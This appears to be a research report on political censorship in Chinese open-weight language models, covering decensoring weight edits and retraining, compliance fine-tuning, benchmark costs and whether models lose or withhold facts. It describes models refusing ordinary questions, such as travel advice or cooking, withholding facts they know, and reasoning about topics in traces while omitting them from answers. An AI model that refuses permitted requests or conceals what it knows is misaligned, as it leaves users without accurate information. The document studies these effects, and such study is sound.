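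### Interpretic's edit of Qwen3.8-27B

A newer Qwen model has been tested less thoroughly. On 31 October 2026, the company Interpretic AI released a decensored variant of Qwen3.8-27B. It asked both the original and the variant 145 political questions in Chinese, using a set that two researchers had published in PNAS Nexus, and had a language model judge the answers. Of the 113 politically sensitive questions, the original gave censored answers to 98 (86.7 percent) and the variant to 4 (3.5 percent).

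Those figures come from *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), a report by the anoni.net community. According to the report, Interpretic's model page describes the method only as a "targeted weight edit" and provides no paper or code. The page also doesn't identify the grading model or state whether a person checked any of the grades. By 1 November, anoni.net had found no outside replication and no response from the Qwen team.

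The anoni.net report gives no scores for either version in mathematics, coding or general knowledge. Interpretic's variant therefore adds to the evidence that an edit can remove nearly all of Qwen's measured censorship, but doesn't show how the edit affects the model's other abilities. The report also covers work by a rival, the security company Hirundo, which used further training to remove similar behaviour from Qwen3-Coder. Hirundo says the altered model produced working apps about as often as the original on ten programming tasks.

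Interpretic tested political questions only in Chinese, where Qwen's censorship seems to be heaviest. According to anoni.net, the public research project SpeechMap found in May 2025 that the earlier Qwen3 models censored criticism of China most thoroughly in Chinese, less thoroughly in English, and only in some cases in Finnish. This supports the shallow view without relying on edited models, because a model that withholds an answer in Chinese but gives it in Finnish still has the information.

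### Whether the new answers are true

A model that stops refusing to answer may start making things up. Interpretic warns that a substantive answer isn't necessarily correct, and García-Ferrero and colleagues measured refusals without checking facts. They report that Qwen knew a good deal about the censored subjects, including competing viewpoints, but this is their impression from reading answers, and they did not measure it.

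*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* removed the political direction from four models and checked the accuracy of their answers to 32 prompts. Three models answered accurately, but Qwen did not. The paper's explanation is that the direction in that model is "entangled with factual knowledge", so removing it also damages the knowledge. Thirty-two prompts is a small sample, and another Qwen model might behave differently. But the result is compatible with Multiverse's, since a model can refuse less and keep its mathematics scores while still giving wrong answers about Tiananmen.

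Separate evidence suggests that Qwen retains at least some of the facts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge* reports that Qwen3-32B, when asked the same questions repeatedly, sometimes answered correctly and sometimes stated falsehoods. A model that had lost the information could hardly give correct answers except by luck. However, the researchers deliberately chose questions that produced this mix, so their results can't be used to estimate how much of the censored material Qwen knows.

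Removing political censorship also involves more than stopping refusals. *What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights (Qwen 3.5)* found that the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 refuses questions on Tiananmen, produces propaganda on Taiwan, Xinjiang and Falun Gong, and deflects questions about Xi Jinping and how the party governs.

Nous Research, an American AI company, worked on Qwen3.8-27B, the same model that Interpretic had edited. Like Perplexity, it retrained the model on new answers, and it then measured both factual accuracy and propaganda. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes a test of 803 prompts, each with two to four facts that a good answer should contain. Grok 4.7 graded the answers without seeing which model had written them, and had to quote the offending phrase whenever it found propaganda. After the retraining, the share of answers adopting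 the Chinese government's account fell from 22 percent to 0.9 percent, and the average score for facts rose from 2.32 to 2.98 out of 5. Nous published the prompts and grading scripts, so others can repeat the test. *Arete-27B* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, notes that all the prompts were in English.

Arete may have improved because it stopped suppressing facts the original Qwen already knew. It could also have learned new ones, because it trained on answers from Inkling, a stronger model that scored 3.96. But an answer that denies even one required fact scores zero. If the 22 percent of the original Qwen's answers that were propagandistic had all scored zero, its other answers must have averaged 2.32 ÷ 0.78, or 2.97, which is almost exactly Arete's overall score. Dropping the official line would then account for the whole improvement. The actual split between the two explanations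 is less clear, because the 22 percent includes some answers that stated the facts and then endorsed the government's conduct.

Even with the propaganda gone, Arete leaves out many of the facts that Nous looked for, but political training may not be the reason. Google's Gemma 4 31B, which is about the same size and adopted the official line in only 0.5 percent of its answers, scored 2.58, compared with 2.88 for Arete and 2.24 for the original Qwen under the same sampling settings.

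## What happened to performance when models were made more compliant

Decensoring experiments remove the effects of political training and check whether the model improves. In 2025 two Chinese teams each did the opposite, training DeepSeek's R1 to follow Chinese content rules more closely and then measuring its general ability again. One team came from Huawei and Zhejiang University, the other from the state-owned telecoms company China Unicom, and both called the result DeepSeek-R1-Safe. Both reported small losses in general ability. DeepSeek had already trained R1 to conform, so these results show the effect of extra compliance training but not of the original political training.

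### The version from Huawei and Zhejiang University

Huawei presented its model at its annual conference in Shanghai in September 2025. Baptista reported for Reuters that Huawei trained it on 1,000 of its own Ascend chips, apparently without DeepSeek's involvement. Huawei said the model was "nearly 100% successful" at resisting ordinary prompts for toxic speech, politically sensitive content and incitement to illegal activity. The success rate dropped to 40 percent when testers disguised the requests with role play, invented scenarios or coded text. The company reported an overall safety score of 83 percent and a loss of less than 1 percent in general performance compared with R1.

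The AI Track's *Huawei and Zhejiang University Launch DeepSeek-R1-Safe at Huawei Connect 2025* lists the tests behind that last figure as MMLU, GSM8K and C-Eval, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions in Chinese. Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules*, describes C-Eval as a test of "counterfactual text generation", probably confusing it with another benchmark that has almost the same name.

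According to the project's repository page, Zhejiang University and Huawei's *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*, the team built a collection of safety examples in Chinese and English, based on Chinese and foreign laws and on "core values". Each example paired a safe reply with the reasoning that led to it. The team fine-tuned R1 on these examples and then applied reinforcement learning. The page says the model kept its reasoning performance but gives no scores, so the 1 percent is hard to interpret. It could be an average over the three tests or the worst of the three, and it could mean one percentage point or 1 percent of R1's score.

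The choice of tests matters more than that ambiguity. Good models already solve nearly all of GSM8K, so a one-point drop from 97 to 96 percent means a third more mistakes. None of the three tests covers programming or long chains of reasoning. Easy tests can miss serious damage. When Perplexity's server was faulty, R1 1776 handled short family-tree problems about as well as R1 and failed only on the long ones. C-Eval is useful because it tests models in Chinese, the language of R1 1776's one large loss, while most tests of decensored models were in English.

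Huawei also said its model's overall safety score was 8 to 15 percent better than those of several rivals, including the original R1. If those are percentage points, R1 already scored between 68 and 75 on the same test. The new training closed only part of the gap between R1's score and a perfect one, and it seems to have taught the model to recognise plainly worded requests more than disguised ones. A change that shallow might well reduce performance very little. Training that also held up against disguised prompts could reduce it more, and Huawei's result doesn't rule that out.

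The team published the weights, so outsiders could run harder tests. But the model needs at least eight of Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 servers, so most independent researchers couldn't run it.

### China Unicom's seven models

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) describe the Unicom project much more fully in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*. They fine-tuned all the weights of R1 (671 billion parameters) and of the six smaller models DeepSeek had distilled from it (1.5 to 70 billion) on about 50,000 examples. Some examples dealt with risky requests, in areas such as discrimination and infringement of rights. The rest were worked examples of reasoning, which the team included because it expected safety examples alone to weaken the models' reasoning.

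The safety test had two parts. In one, the model answered multiple-choice questions about which content was risky. In the other, it faced questions that it should refuse, ideally while pointing the user towards a responsible view. These are the averages for the seven models, in percent:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Risky content identified correctly | 73.63 | 84.35 |
| Risky questions refused | 60.54 | 68.93 |
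| Replies judged responsible | 53.01 | 67.73 |
| Replies judged harmful | 2.78 | 1.33 |

(The paper's text puts the rise in refusals at 18.39 points. Its own averages give 8.39.)

The team then repeated three capability tests. The range of changes across the models, in percentage points, was:

| Test | Worst change | Best change |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | −3.1 (Llama, 8 billion) | +1.1 (Qwen, 14 billion) |
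| GPQA | −1.8 (R1, 671 billion) | +5.0 (Qwen, 14 billion) |
| LiveCodeBench | −4.1 | −0.3 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training did not significantly impair reasoning. That seems fair for mathematics and science, where some models improved and others got worse. But all seven models got worse at programming, which fits the definition of an alignment tax. If the training had no effect and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, all seven would fall only once in 128 tries. The losses are small, and they argue that the gains in safety substantially outweigh them. That judgement depends on priorities, and a developer who cares mainly about code might disagree.

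The cause of the drop in performance is much less clear. Any fine-tuning can weaken skills that the new examples don't exercise, and the paper doesn't break down its reasoning examples by subject. If most of them were mathematics problems, programming skills would have been less protected. The team didn't train a copy on the safety examples alone or on the reasoning examples alone, so nobody can separate their effects. Learning to refuse discriminatory requests doesn't teach a model chemistry, so the five-point gain on GPQA means either that the reasoning examples helped or that the score is noisy. If the reasoning examples helped, they could also have hidden some damage from the safety examples.

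The models that became much more compliant did not consistently lose more ability, as they should have if compliance itself did the damage. R1 gained the most in identifying risky content (20.29 points) and in refusals (13.39), and it also had the largest fall on GPQA. But the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gained the most in responsible replies (18.36 points) and improved more than any other model in both mathematics and science. This is a rough check, and seven models are too few to settle the question.

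### How much of the Unicom test was political

"Safety" covers many kinds of risk in these papers. The Unicom team used a public test introduced in *CHiSafetyBench* (2024), with 1,567 multiple-choice questions and another 563 risky questions. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), an earlier Unicom paper, describes the test as following a Chinese standard. The test sorts risks into 31 categories, as does the national standard that now governs such models.

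Political subjects come under a heading called "violation of values". The percentages that Zhang and colleagues report fit only one set of totals, which implies that the heading covers 399 of the multiple-choice questions, or about a quarter, and 266 of the 463 questions that models should refuse, or more than half. The other 197 refusal questions concern discrimination. The original set had 563 refusal questions, but the percentages don't fit that total, so the team probably used a shorter version.

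Even the values questions are only partly political, since they cover terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography as well as separatism. Meta's Llama 3.3, which was not trained to satisfy Chinese regulators, refused 72 percent of them before DeepSeek or Unicom altered it, though it would presumably have answered an ordinary question about Tiananmen. So any cautious model would probably refuse most of these questions, and a higher refusal rate on them is weak evidence of greater political conformity.

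The one strongly political result is on multiple-choice questions about inciting separatism, where R1's accuracy rose by 72 points, its largest gain in any of the 31 categories. Part of the gain may come from the question format, because R1 tends to answer sensitive questions with a stock statement, which scores nothing when the task is to pick an option. Learning to pick one would raise the score without bringing R1's answers any closer to the official line. If the gain does reflect political training, R1's scores on the capability benchmarks fell only slightly with it, by 1.8 points on GPQA and, going by the ranges above, at most 3.1 on MATH-500 and 4.1 on LiveCodeBench.

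Neither DeepSeek-R1-Safe project isolated the political part of its training, but a small American experiment did. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) added up to 30 censored answers about Taiwan to the training data of a small Qwen model and found that its mathematics and science scores were largely unaffected.

### R1-0528, stricter and stronger

DeepSeek made R1 more compliant in R1-0528, the update it released on 28 May 2025. The research project SpeechMap asked successive DeepSeek models 50 sensitive questions about China in Chinese, English and Finnish, and used another model to classify each response as complete, evasive or a refusal. The China Media Project reported that, in Chinese, the V3 model of December 2024 gave complete answers to 52 percent of the questions, the original R1 to 30 percent, and R1-0528 to only 2 percent, or one question.

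The style of the answers also changed. Asked about disputes in the South China Sea, R1 had given a detailed reply with a slight official slant, while R1-0528 opened by declaring that China's claims were well grounded in history and law. Stock answers also spread beyond Chinese politics. Asked in Chinese about Donald Trump's grievances against Harvard University, R1-0528 replied that China does not comment on the domestic affairs of the United States.

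Over the same four months the model became much more capable. DeepSeek published scores for both versions, including these:

| Test | R1 | R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 70.0 | 87.5 |
| HMMT 2025 (a harder mathematics contest) | 41.7 | 79.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5 | 81.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 63.5 | 73.3 |
| SWE Verified (repairing real software) | 49.2 | 57.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1 | 27.8 |

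Artificial Analysis also found a large improvement, so the evidence for the gain doesn't come only from DeepSeek. The gain shows that a developer can tighten political control and still produce a better model. It doesn't show whether, or by how much, the control reduced performance, because DeepSeek changed other things at the same time. VentureBeat reported that the company credited more computing power and better algorithms in post-training. The new version also used an average of 23,000 tokens on each AIME question, up from 12,000 for R1. If those changes added 20.5 points on AIME 2025 and the extra political training took away three, the published score would still have risen by 17.5.

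The comparison is also weaker because the tests in the table are almost entirely in English. R1-0528 became far stricter than R1 in Chinese but slightly more open in English. If political training mainly harms performance in the language where the model conforms, the harm would not show up in these scores.

The SimpleQA score fell by 2.3 points, while the others rose. Refusals are an unlikely cause, because the model had become no more reluctant to answer in English. DeepSeek had concentrated on reasoning, and longer reasoning does little to help a model with a short factual question if it doesn't know the answer. The fall could still reflect some loss of knowledge, from political training or from anything else in the update.

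### Comparisons between different models

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in 2025, seems at first to support the opposite view, that censorship may have made R1 less capable. Naseh and colleagues gave it 10,030 English prompts that R1 had censored, and it clearly refused only 13. They describe its performance as comparable to R1's, although R1 has about 20 times as many parameters.

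The count overstates the gap. The researchers chose the prompts because R1 censored them, so R1's censorship rate was 100 percent by design. In 97.3 percent of cases R1 gave a stock reply favourable to China, and it refused outright only about 270 times. The fair comparison on refusals is therefore between QwQ-32B's 13 and R1's 270 or so. The researchers say that QwQ-32B showed no strong pattern of censorship, so it probably was the more open model. But another company built it with different data and methods, and any of these differences could explain how such a small model kept up with R1.

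QwQ-32B also shows that a Chinese company could censor its service while leaving the model's weights fairly permissive. The same model was much stricter on Alibaba's official website, where the company seems to have relied on outside filters. Such filters don't harm the model itself, but the national standard now leaves less room for this approach.

Chinese models still differ considerably in how closely they follow the official line. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports a comparison by the testing company Vals AI, which asked 25 models hundreds of sensitive questions in several languages and scored the answers from −1, the least favourable to the Chinese government, to +1. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3.8 Max appear at the most favourable end. MiMo V2.6 Pro scored lowest of the ten Chinese models, apparently below Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When asked whether China violates human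 rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes". The German company Aleph Alpha found a similar spread in September 2026. *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (Jarvis AI, 2026) reports that the company tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics, and that the share of balanced answers ranged from 17 to 41 percent.

The Vals AI ranking shows no obvious sign that the most compliant models are the weakest, a pattern one might expect if political training made models much less capable. R1, now one of the weakest models in the comparison, ranks next to the far newer Qwen3.8 Max. Kimi K3 leans further towards Beijing than smaller and faster models such as Ling 3.1 Flash.

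Even a clear relation between lean and ability would not show whether political training makes models less capable, because lean is a poor measure of how much of that training a model has had. The Korean model Solar Pro 4 appears to lean further towards Beijing than four of the Chinese models, and the American Laguna S 2.1 further than two, though neither developer answers to Chinese regulators. Most of the models Vals AI tested, including American ones, also gave answers more favourable to China when asked in Simplified Chinese. Some of the lean probably comes from the text the models learned from.

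The scores also depend on how refusals are counted. Vals AI's chart can count a refusal as 0, count it as +1 or leave it out. If refusals count as 0, a model that refuses everything looks perfectly neutral, even if its developer trained it more heavily for political conformity than any other model. This matters for DeepSeek, whose latest model often refuses political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely refuse and tend to endorse the official position instead.

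Even with a perfect measure of political training, comparing companies' models would not isolate its effect, because the companies differ in almost everything else. Suppose the training lowers a model's score by two points, but the strictest company can afford enough extra computing power to raise its score by ten. Its model will score eight points higher than an otherwise similar model without the training or the extra computing power, and political training will appear to improve performance.

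There is some reason to think that more capable models face stricter political controls. The China Media Project attributes the tighter restrictions on DeepSeek's models to the company's success. DeepSeek's founder met China's premier in January 2025 and attended a symposium with Xi Jinping the next month, and by the end of February, 72 local governments were adapting its models for their services. The international version of Manus, an AI agent with roots in China and a much smaller following, discussed Tiananmen freely. If officials press hardest on the companies with the best models, those models will tend to be the most compliant, and a comparison across companies will understate any harm the training does to performance.

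## The case for a confined cost: facts and reasoning about China

In the experiments so far, models mostly kept their ability in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, whether researchers removed the effects of political training or added more of it. One would expect this result if the training did no harm, but also if it did harm only on restricted subjects, because the usual benchmarks include few questions about them. If one question in 200 touched such a subject, a model that refused all of those questions would lose at most half a percentage point.

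There is good evidence, some of it from DeepSeek itself, that Chinese models do badly on restricted subjects. It is less clear how far the restrictions extend, and whether the models have lost the relevant knowledge or only withhold it.

### The points R1 lost on Chinese SimpleQA

In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* reported that R1 had scored 63.7 percent on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions in Chinese, compared with 68.0 percent for DeepSeek's older V3 model. The company attributed the lower score to R1 declining some of the questions after "safety RL", reinforcement learning meant to make answers safe. Without that training, DeepSeek wrote, R1 would have scored above 70 percent.

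A later version of the paper includes scores from each stage of R1's development. This makes it one of the few before-and-after comparisons that a Chinese developer has published. The last stage was a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct reasoning, helpful answers and safe ones:

| Test | Before the last stage | After it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese SimpleQA | 66.9 | 63.7 | −3.2 |
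| SimpleQA (English) | 24.9 | 30.1 | +5.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 78.1 | 79.8 | +1.7 |

R1 got better at factual questions in English and at competition mathematics, but worse at factual questions in Chinese. Its score on C-Eval's Chinese exam questions rose over the same training stage, so it had not become worse at Chinese in general.

The refusals probably lowered the Chinese score by more than the 3.2 points it fell, because other parts of the last stage were improving the model. If the Chinese score had risen by 5.2 points, as the English one did, R1 would have reached 72.1, which is consistent with DeepSeek's estimate of more than 70. By that estimate, the refusals lowered R1's score by at least 6.3 points.

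A simple formula separates knowledge from willingness. Let k be the share of questions that a model can answer correctly, and w the share of those that it is willing to answer. Then

score = k × w

If R1 knew the correct answer to at least 70 percent of the questions (k ≥ 0.70) and scored 0.637, it gave at most 91 percent of the correct answers it knew (w ≤ 0.91) and withheld at least 9 percent. A model that had forgotten those answers would have a lower k and a w of 1, and could get the same score. Only someone who has seen the answers can tell the two cases apart, and DeepSeek attributed the loss to refusals.

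DeepSeek did not publish the refused questions, and "safety" covers much more than politics. The company trained its safety scorer on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe under its own guidelines. But short factual questions rarely involve anything dangerous, so politics is the most likely reason for refusing one. The comparison could also miss some of the political training, because any political examples in the fine-tuning before the last stage would have affected both scores.

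### 145 questions about Chinese politics

Chinese SimpleQA touches on restricted subjects only by accident. Pan and Xu studied such subjects directly in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, published in PNAS Nexus in February 2026. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, putting each question to most of the models 100 times, in separate conversations. They took their subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked, and events that censors had removed from Chinese social media. Interpretic later used the questions to test an edited Qwen model.

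The table gives results for questions in Chinese, averaged where the researchers tried several settings. The lengths come from the study's supplement, are in characters, and exclude refusals. Thirty of the 145 questions were less sensitive and covered subjects on which Chinese sources publish freely, such as Deng Xiaoping or the Charity Law.

| Model | Refused (%) | Completely inaccurate (%) | Length, all questions | Length, less sensitive questions |
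|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China, 2023) | 60.2 | 8.3 | 337 | 422 |
| DeepSeek (China, 2025) | 36.5 | 22.0 | 406 | 591 |
| Ernie Bot (China, 2023) | 31.9 | 17.7 | 247 | 322 |
| ChatGLM (China, 2023) | 9.9 | 8.6 | 447 | 457 |
| GPT-4 (US, 2023) | 2.0 | 10.4 | 386 | 415 |
| GPT-3.5 (US, 2023) | 0.0 | 6.6 | 516 | 546 |
| GPT-4o (US, 2025) | 0.0 | 7.9 | 982 | 1,114 |

(The other two models, both versions of Meta's Llama 2, refused less than 3 percent of the questions.)

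The Chinese models clearly refused more often than the American ones, but the gap in accuracy varied by model. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were completely wrong about as often as the American models, while Ernie Bot and DeepSeek were completely wrong two or three times as often. Judging by BaiChuan's figures, the researchers seem to have counted refusals separately from wrong answers. If so, at least half of DeepSeek's responses were either refusals or completely wrong.

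Pan and Xu found three kinds of wrong answer. Some disputed the question. One reply said that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others left out the main point. One model described internet censorship as lawful management that creates "a clean space", without mentioning the Great Firewall. The rest were made up, such as a Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

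Pan and Xu report that the Chinese models' answers were shorter on average even excluding refusals, but much of that difference comes from GPT-4o, which writes long answers to everything. It is more informative to compare each model's answers across all the questions with its own answers to the less sensitive ones. DeepSeek's were 31 percent shorter across all the questions. For the three American models in the table, the difference was between 6 and 12 percent, perhaps because dissidents and local protests are more obscure than national leaders. Obscurity alone is therefore unlikely to explain why DeepSeek's answers were so much shorter.

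Censored training text seems to explain only part of why the Chinese models refuse more often. Decades of censorship have removed a great deal from the Chinese internet, particularly about protests, so a model trained on it may never have read about some of these events. Pan and Xu tested this explanation by asking the same questions in English. All the models refused more often in Chinese, as one would expect if the training text mattered, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. The Chinese models also refused the 30 less sensitive questions far less often, which general technical weakness would not explain.

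Pan and Xu conclude that government rules may be an important factor, but caution that their observational study does not establish a cause. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, came out before the *Interim Measures* took effect. That is consistent with regulation increasing refusals, but Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain why it refused less.

The study has two further limits as evidence about training. Three of its four Chinese models date from 2023. The researchers used the models through online services, so company filters may have caused some of the refusals. The basic finding still holds, though. Most answers in Aleph Alpha's September 2026 test were also unbalanced. According to Jarvis AI, the models repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused.

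### What happens inside an answer

Naseh and colleagues found that R1 skipped its usual reasoning on the 10,030 English prompts it censored, leaving the trace empty and giving only a stock statement or refusal. For example, when asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, it wrote a paragraph on the "One-China principle" and included no history.

To get a sample that did not depend on R1's responses, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored every question on 66 of the subjects, giving the user no reasoning. The lowest censorship rate was 67 percent, for the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that led to famine around 1960.

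DeepSeek's training method may explain the empty traces. *DeepSeek-R1* says that the company judged helpfulness only on the final answer, to interfere less with the reasoning, but judged safety on the whole response, including the trace. Because an empty trace cannot contain anything unsafe, a model trained this way could learn that writing no reasoning is the surest way to score well on a sensitive question. Nobody has tested this explanation, and training on example answers without traces could have taught the same habit.

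R1 sometimes reasons about a sensitive subject but leaves that reasoning out of its answer. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored elsewhere, using DeepSeek's own online service in February and March 2025. Twelve topics, or 1.9 percent, produced an error message or a blank. For another 72 topics, or 11.1 percent, the trace contained at least one keyword from the topic but the answer contained none. This happened most often with legal institutions, politics and historical events, and did not happen with any of 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the Suez Canal blockage of 2021.

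Counting keywords is crude, because an answer can discuss a topic in other words. But Qiu and colleagues also looked at the answers and found that the 72 topics mostly involved criticism of the government or calls for collective action.

They also tried to measure subtler omissions. They gave R1's traces to DeepSeek's V3 model, had it write answers from them, and treated these as the answers R1 should have given. The words that V3 used and R1 left out included "objective", "data", "government" and "transparency", while R1 more often used words such as "innovation" that are common in the party newspaper, People's Daily. This part of the study is weaker because V3 has its own way of writing and may respond to a finished analysis by evaluating it, which could explain words like "objective". The comparison also assumes that V3 does not suppress anything itself.

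Naseh and colleagues found empty reasoning traces, while Qiu and colleagues found a trace for nearly all of their 646 topics. The choice of prompts probably explains most of the difference, since many of those topics, including business and environmental ones, were ones R1 was unlikely to avoid.

### R1 and DeepSeek's less restricted models

If later training made R1 worse on these subjects, DeepSeek models with less of that training should do better. Naseh and colleagues gave V3 the same 10,030 prompts, and it censored 13.4 percent of them. They had selected only prompts that R1 censored, so the comparison exaggerates the gap between the two models. But V3 and R1 started from the same pretrained model, so V3's answers suggest that pretraining had supplied the information.

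Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, found a similar difference on Taiwan. Ko asked 17 models ten questions in Traditional Chinese and in English, including "Is Taiwan a country?" and "Who is the President of Taiwan?" DeepSeek Chat, the company's earlier general-purpose model, passed five of the ten in Chinese, while R1 passed none in either language. R1's reasoning traces also contained the official position, including a reminder to convey the One China principle accurately. In these cases R1 reasoned from the official position rather than reaching one conclusion and reporting another.

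Ten questions is a very small sample. If neither model were stricter than the other, the five questions on which they differed in Chinese would all differ in the same direction by chance about one time in 16. The English results allow almost no comparison, because DeepSeek Chat passed only one question.

The scoring measures a political position as well as knowledge. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China (Taiwan), so a model could name the right capital and still fail. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, did most of the scoring. The French model Mistral Large 3 passed only four questions in Chinese and three in English, although no Chinese regulator oversees its developer. A low score therefore does not prove political training, though R1 scored zero, lower than any Western model.

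How censorship is measured matters just as much for DeepSeek's distilled models. Perplexity found heavy censorship in the distilled Llama, but Naseh and colleagues found that the same model censored only 0.15 percent of their prompts. They counted refusals and stock replies, whereas Perplexity's judges looked for evasive or sanitised answers of any kind. A model distilled from R1 can apparently avoid R1's stock replies and still give slanted answers.

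### Where the restricted area ends

The loss of capability isn't neatly confined to questions about China, which most users could easily avoid. For *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories in April 2026. The questions ranged from the national cuisine to the treatment of the political opposition. Anthropic's Claude then scored how far each answer had drifted from the country in question to China.

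Questions about food, geography, education and most economic subjects produced normal answers. On politically sensitive topics, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 switched to Chinese official messages in about a third of its answers, and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter. When asked how Australia views the current international order, Kimi wrote one sentence about Australia and then praised China's contribution to peace under the Communist Party. The switch depended on the topic, not on whether the country was friendly or hostile to China.

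The language of the question mattered as well. On the ten most sensitive topics, the share of answers in which material about China displaced the subject was:

| Model | English (%) | Mandarin (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41 | 83 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35 | 75 |
| GLM-5 | 8 | 62 |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14 | about 14 |

Taiwan was an exception to the pattern on harmless topics. Qwen declared the island an inalienable part of China before answering a question about Taiwanese cooking. Pan and Xu report that DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

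These results show that restrictions meant for Chinese politics also affect answers about politics elsewhere, and occasionally about food or travel. They are weaker evidence about the models' weights, because CEIAS reached the models through OpenRouter, which passes questions to various hosting companies that may add their own instructions. CEIAS also asked each question only once in each language. But the failures clustered around political topics, and nothing in the results suggests that the models had become worse at describing a country's geography or schools.

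The restricted area is smaller than a list of censored subjects would suggest, because R1 can still process text about them. Naseh and colleagues asked it to summarise or translate 1,965 articles that censors had deleted from the Chinese internet, along with 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, and found no sign of censorship in either task. Training seems to have attached R1's stock replies to direct questions about these subjects rather than to every mention of them.

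Such a habit can spread, as it did in a small Qwen model that they fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning examples and a few censored answers about Taiwan. Thirty such answers were enough to make the model censor its replies to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also began to censor other political subjects, and to answer some questions in biology, chemistry and physics without writing out any reasoning. An answer without written reasoning isn't necessarily wrong, and the model's score on graduate-level science questions did not fall.

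Its mathematics scores are harder to interpret. The model solved 84.6 percent of MATH-500 when trained without any censored answers, and 80.0 to 82.8 percent in the six versions trained with between 1 and 30 of them. The uncensored version more likely had a lucky run than the others were harmed by censored answers. The version with a single censored answer lost 3.6 points, while the version with 20 lost only 1.8, and one answer among a thousand is unlikely to make a model fail 18 more problems out of 500. The researchers would need to repeat the training several times to be sure.

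### Whether the knowledge is lost or withheld

CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) describes Qwen as having "no memory" of Tiananmen Square. If that were literally true, no change of wording, language or task would bring the information out. Some of these changes should work if the information is only suppressed.

Chinese models seem to know many of the facts they leave out. When Naseh and colleagues translated their prompts into other languages, R1 censored 99.6 percent in Chinese but 81.3 percent in Korean and 61.2 percent in Farsi. Like Qwen's franker answers in Finnish, this suggests that the model is withholding information it has. DeepSeek probably trained the refusals mainly in Chinese and English, and they carried over only partly to other languages. The reasoning traces that Qiu and colleagues studied also contained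 terms that the answers left out. Qwen models that were edited without being given new facts began to discuss subjects they had refused before.

Naseh and colleagues checked accuracy more directly. They got the original R1 to reason about questions that it normally censors, and compared 600 of its answers with those of R1 1776, Perplexity's decensored copy. GPT-4.1 judged R1's answer more accurate in 58 percent of cases, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 62.5 percent. In one example, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in 1989, while R1 correctly dated the start of his activism to the late 1970s. The judges were language models that could make mistakes, and they only compared the two answers with each other. Even so, if R1 had lost its knowledge of these subjects, it should not have beaten a copy that Perplexity had trained to discuss them.

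The comparison also means that decensoring may have introduced some of the errors in decensored models, so a false statement by R1 1776 about a dissident is weak evidence that the original R1 had lost the fact.

Some knowledge may be missing from the models, not just suppressed. Pan and Xu note that a completely wrong answer can result from sparse training data as well as from censorship, and the invented answer about Liu Xiaobo looks more like ignorance than evasion. A model trained to hide Liu's identity would more likely refuse or change the subject. But if the text selected for pretraining contained too little about him, possibly because censors had already removed such material from the web, the gap would be an effect of censorship in China, but not of the conformity training that comes after pretraining.

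Training can also change what a model asserts without making it refuse anything. Fortune (2026) reported an experiment in which researchers gave a model additional training on 64,000 texts scripted by the Chinese state. The original model had called China an autocracy, but the retrained one called it democratic and cited the party's idea of "people's democracy". The official account had become its default, though it may still have been able to give the old answer. The official account may also be R1's default when it builds the official position on Taiwan into its reasoning. Users would have to know that something was wrong before they could ask the model to reconsider.

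Chinese developers can also leave more of this knowledge accessible. Ozerov reports that in the test by Vals AI, GLM-5.3 Flash agreed that China violates human rights and pointed to documentation by the United Nations, journalists and academic researchers.

The evidence suggests that models have learned the facts but withhold them on the subjects researchers have tested most, such as Tiananmen, Taiwan and well-known dissidents. The evidence is much thinner for obscure events. A model may give the same reply about a village protest whether it is withholding information or its training data never mentioned the protest, and few researchers have checked which explanation is correct.

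### What a withheld answer costs the user

A withheld answer is not a loss of capability as this report has defined it so far, because R1 can still do the work, as it does in Farsi or when summarising an article. Someone who wants an analysis of Chinese politics may reasonably find this distinction unhelpful. If a model refuses to discuss the detention of Uyghurs, a clothing company checking its cotton suppliers in Xinjiang can't use the facts stored in the model's weights.

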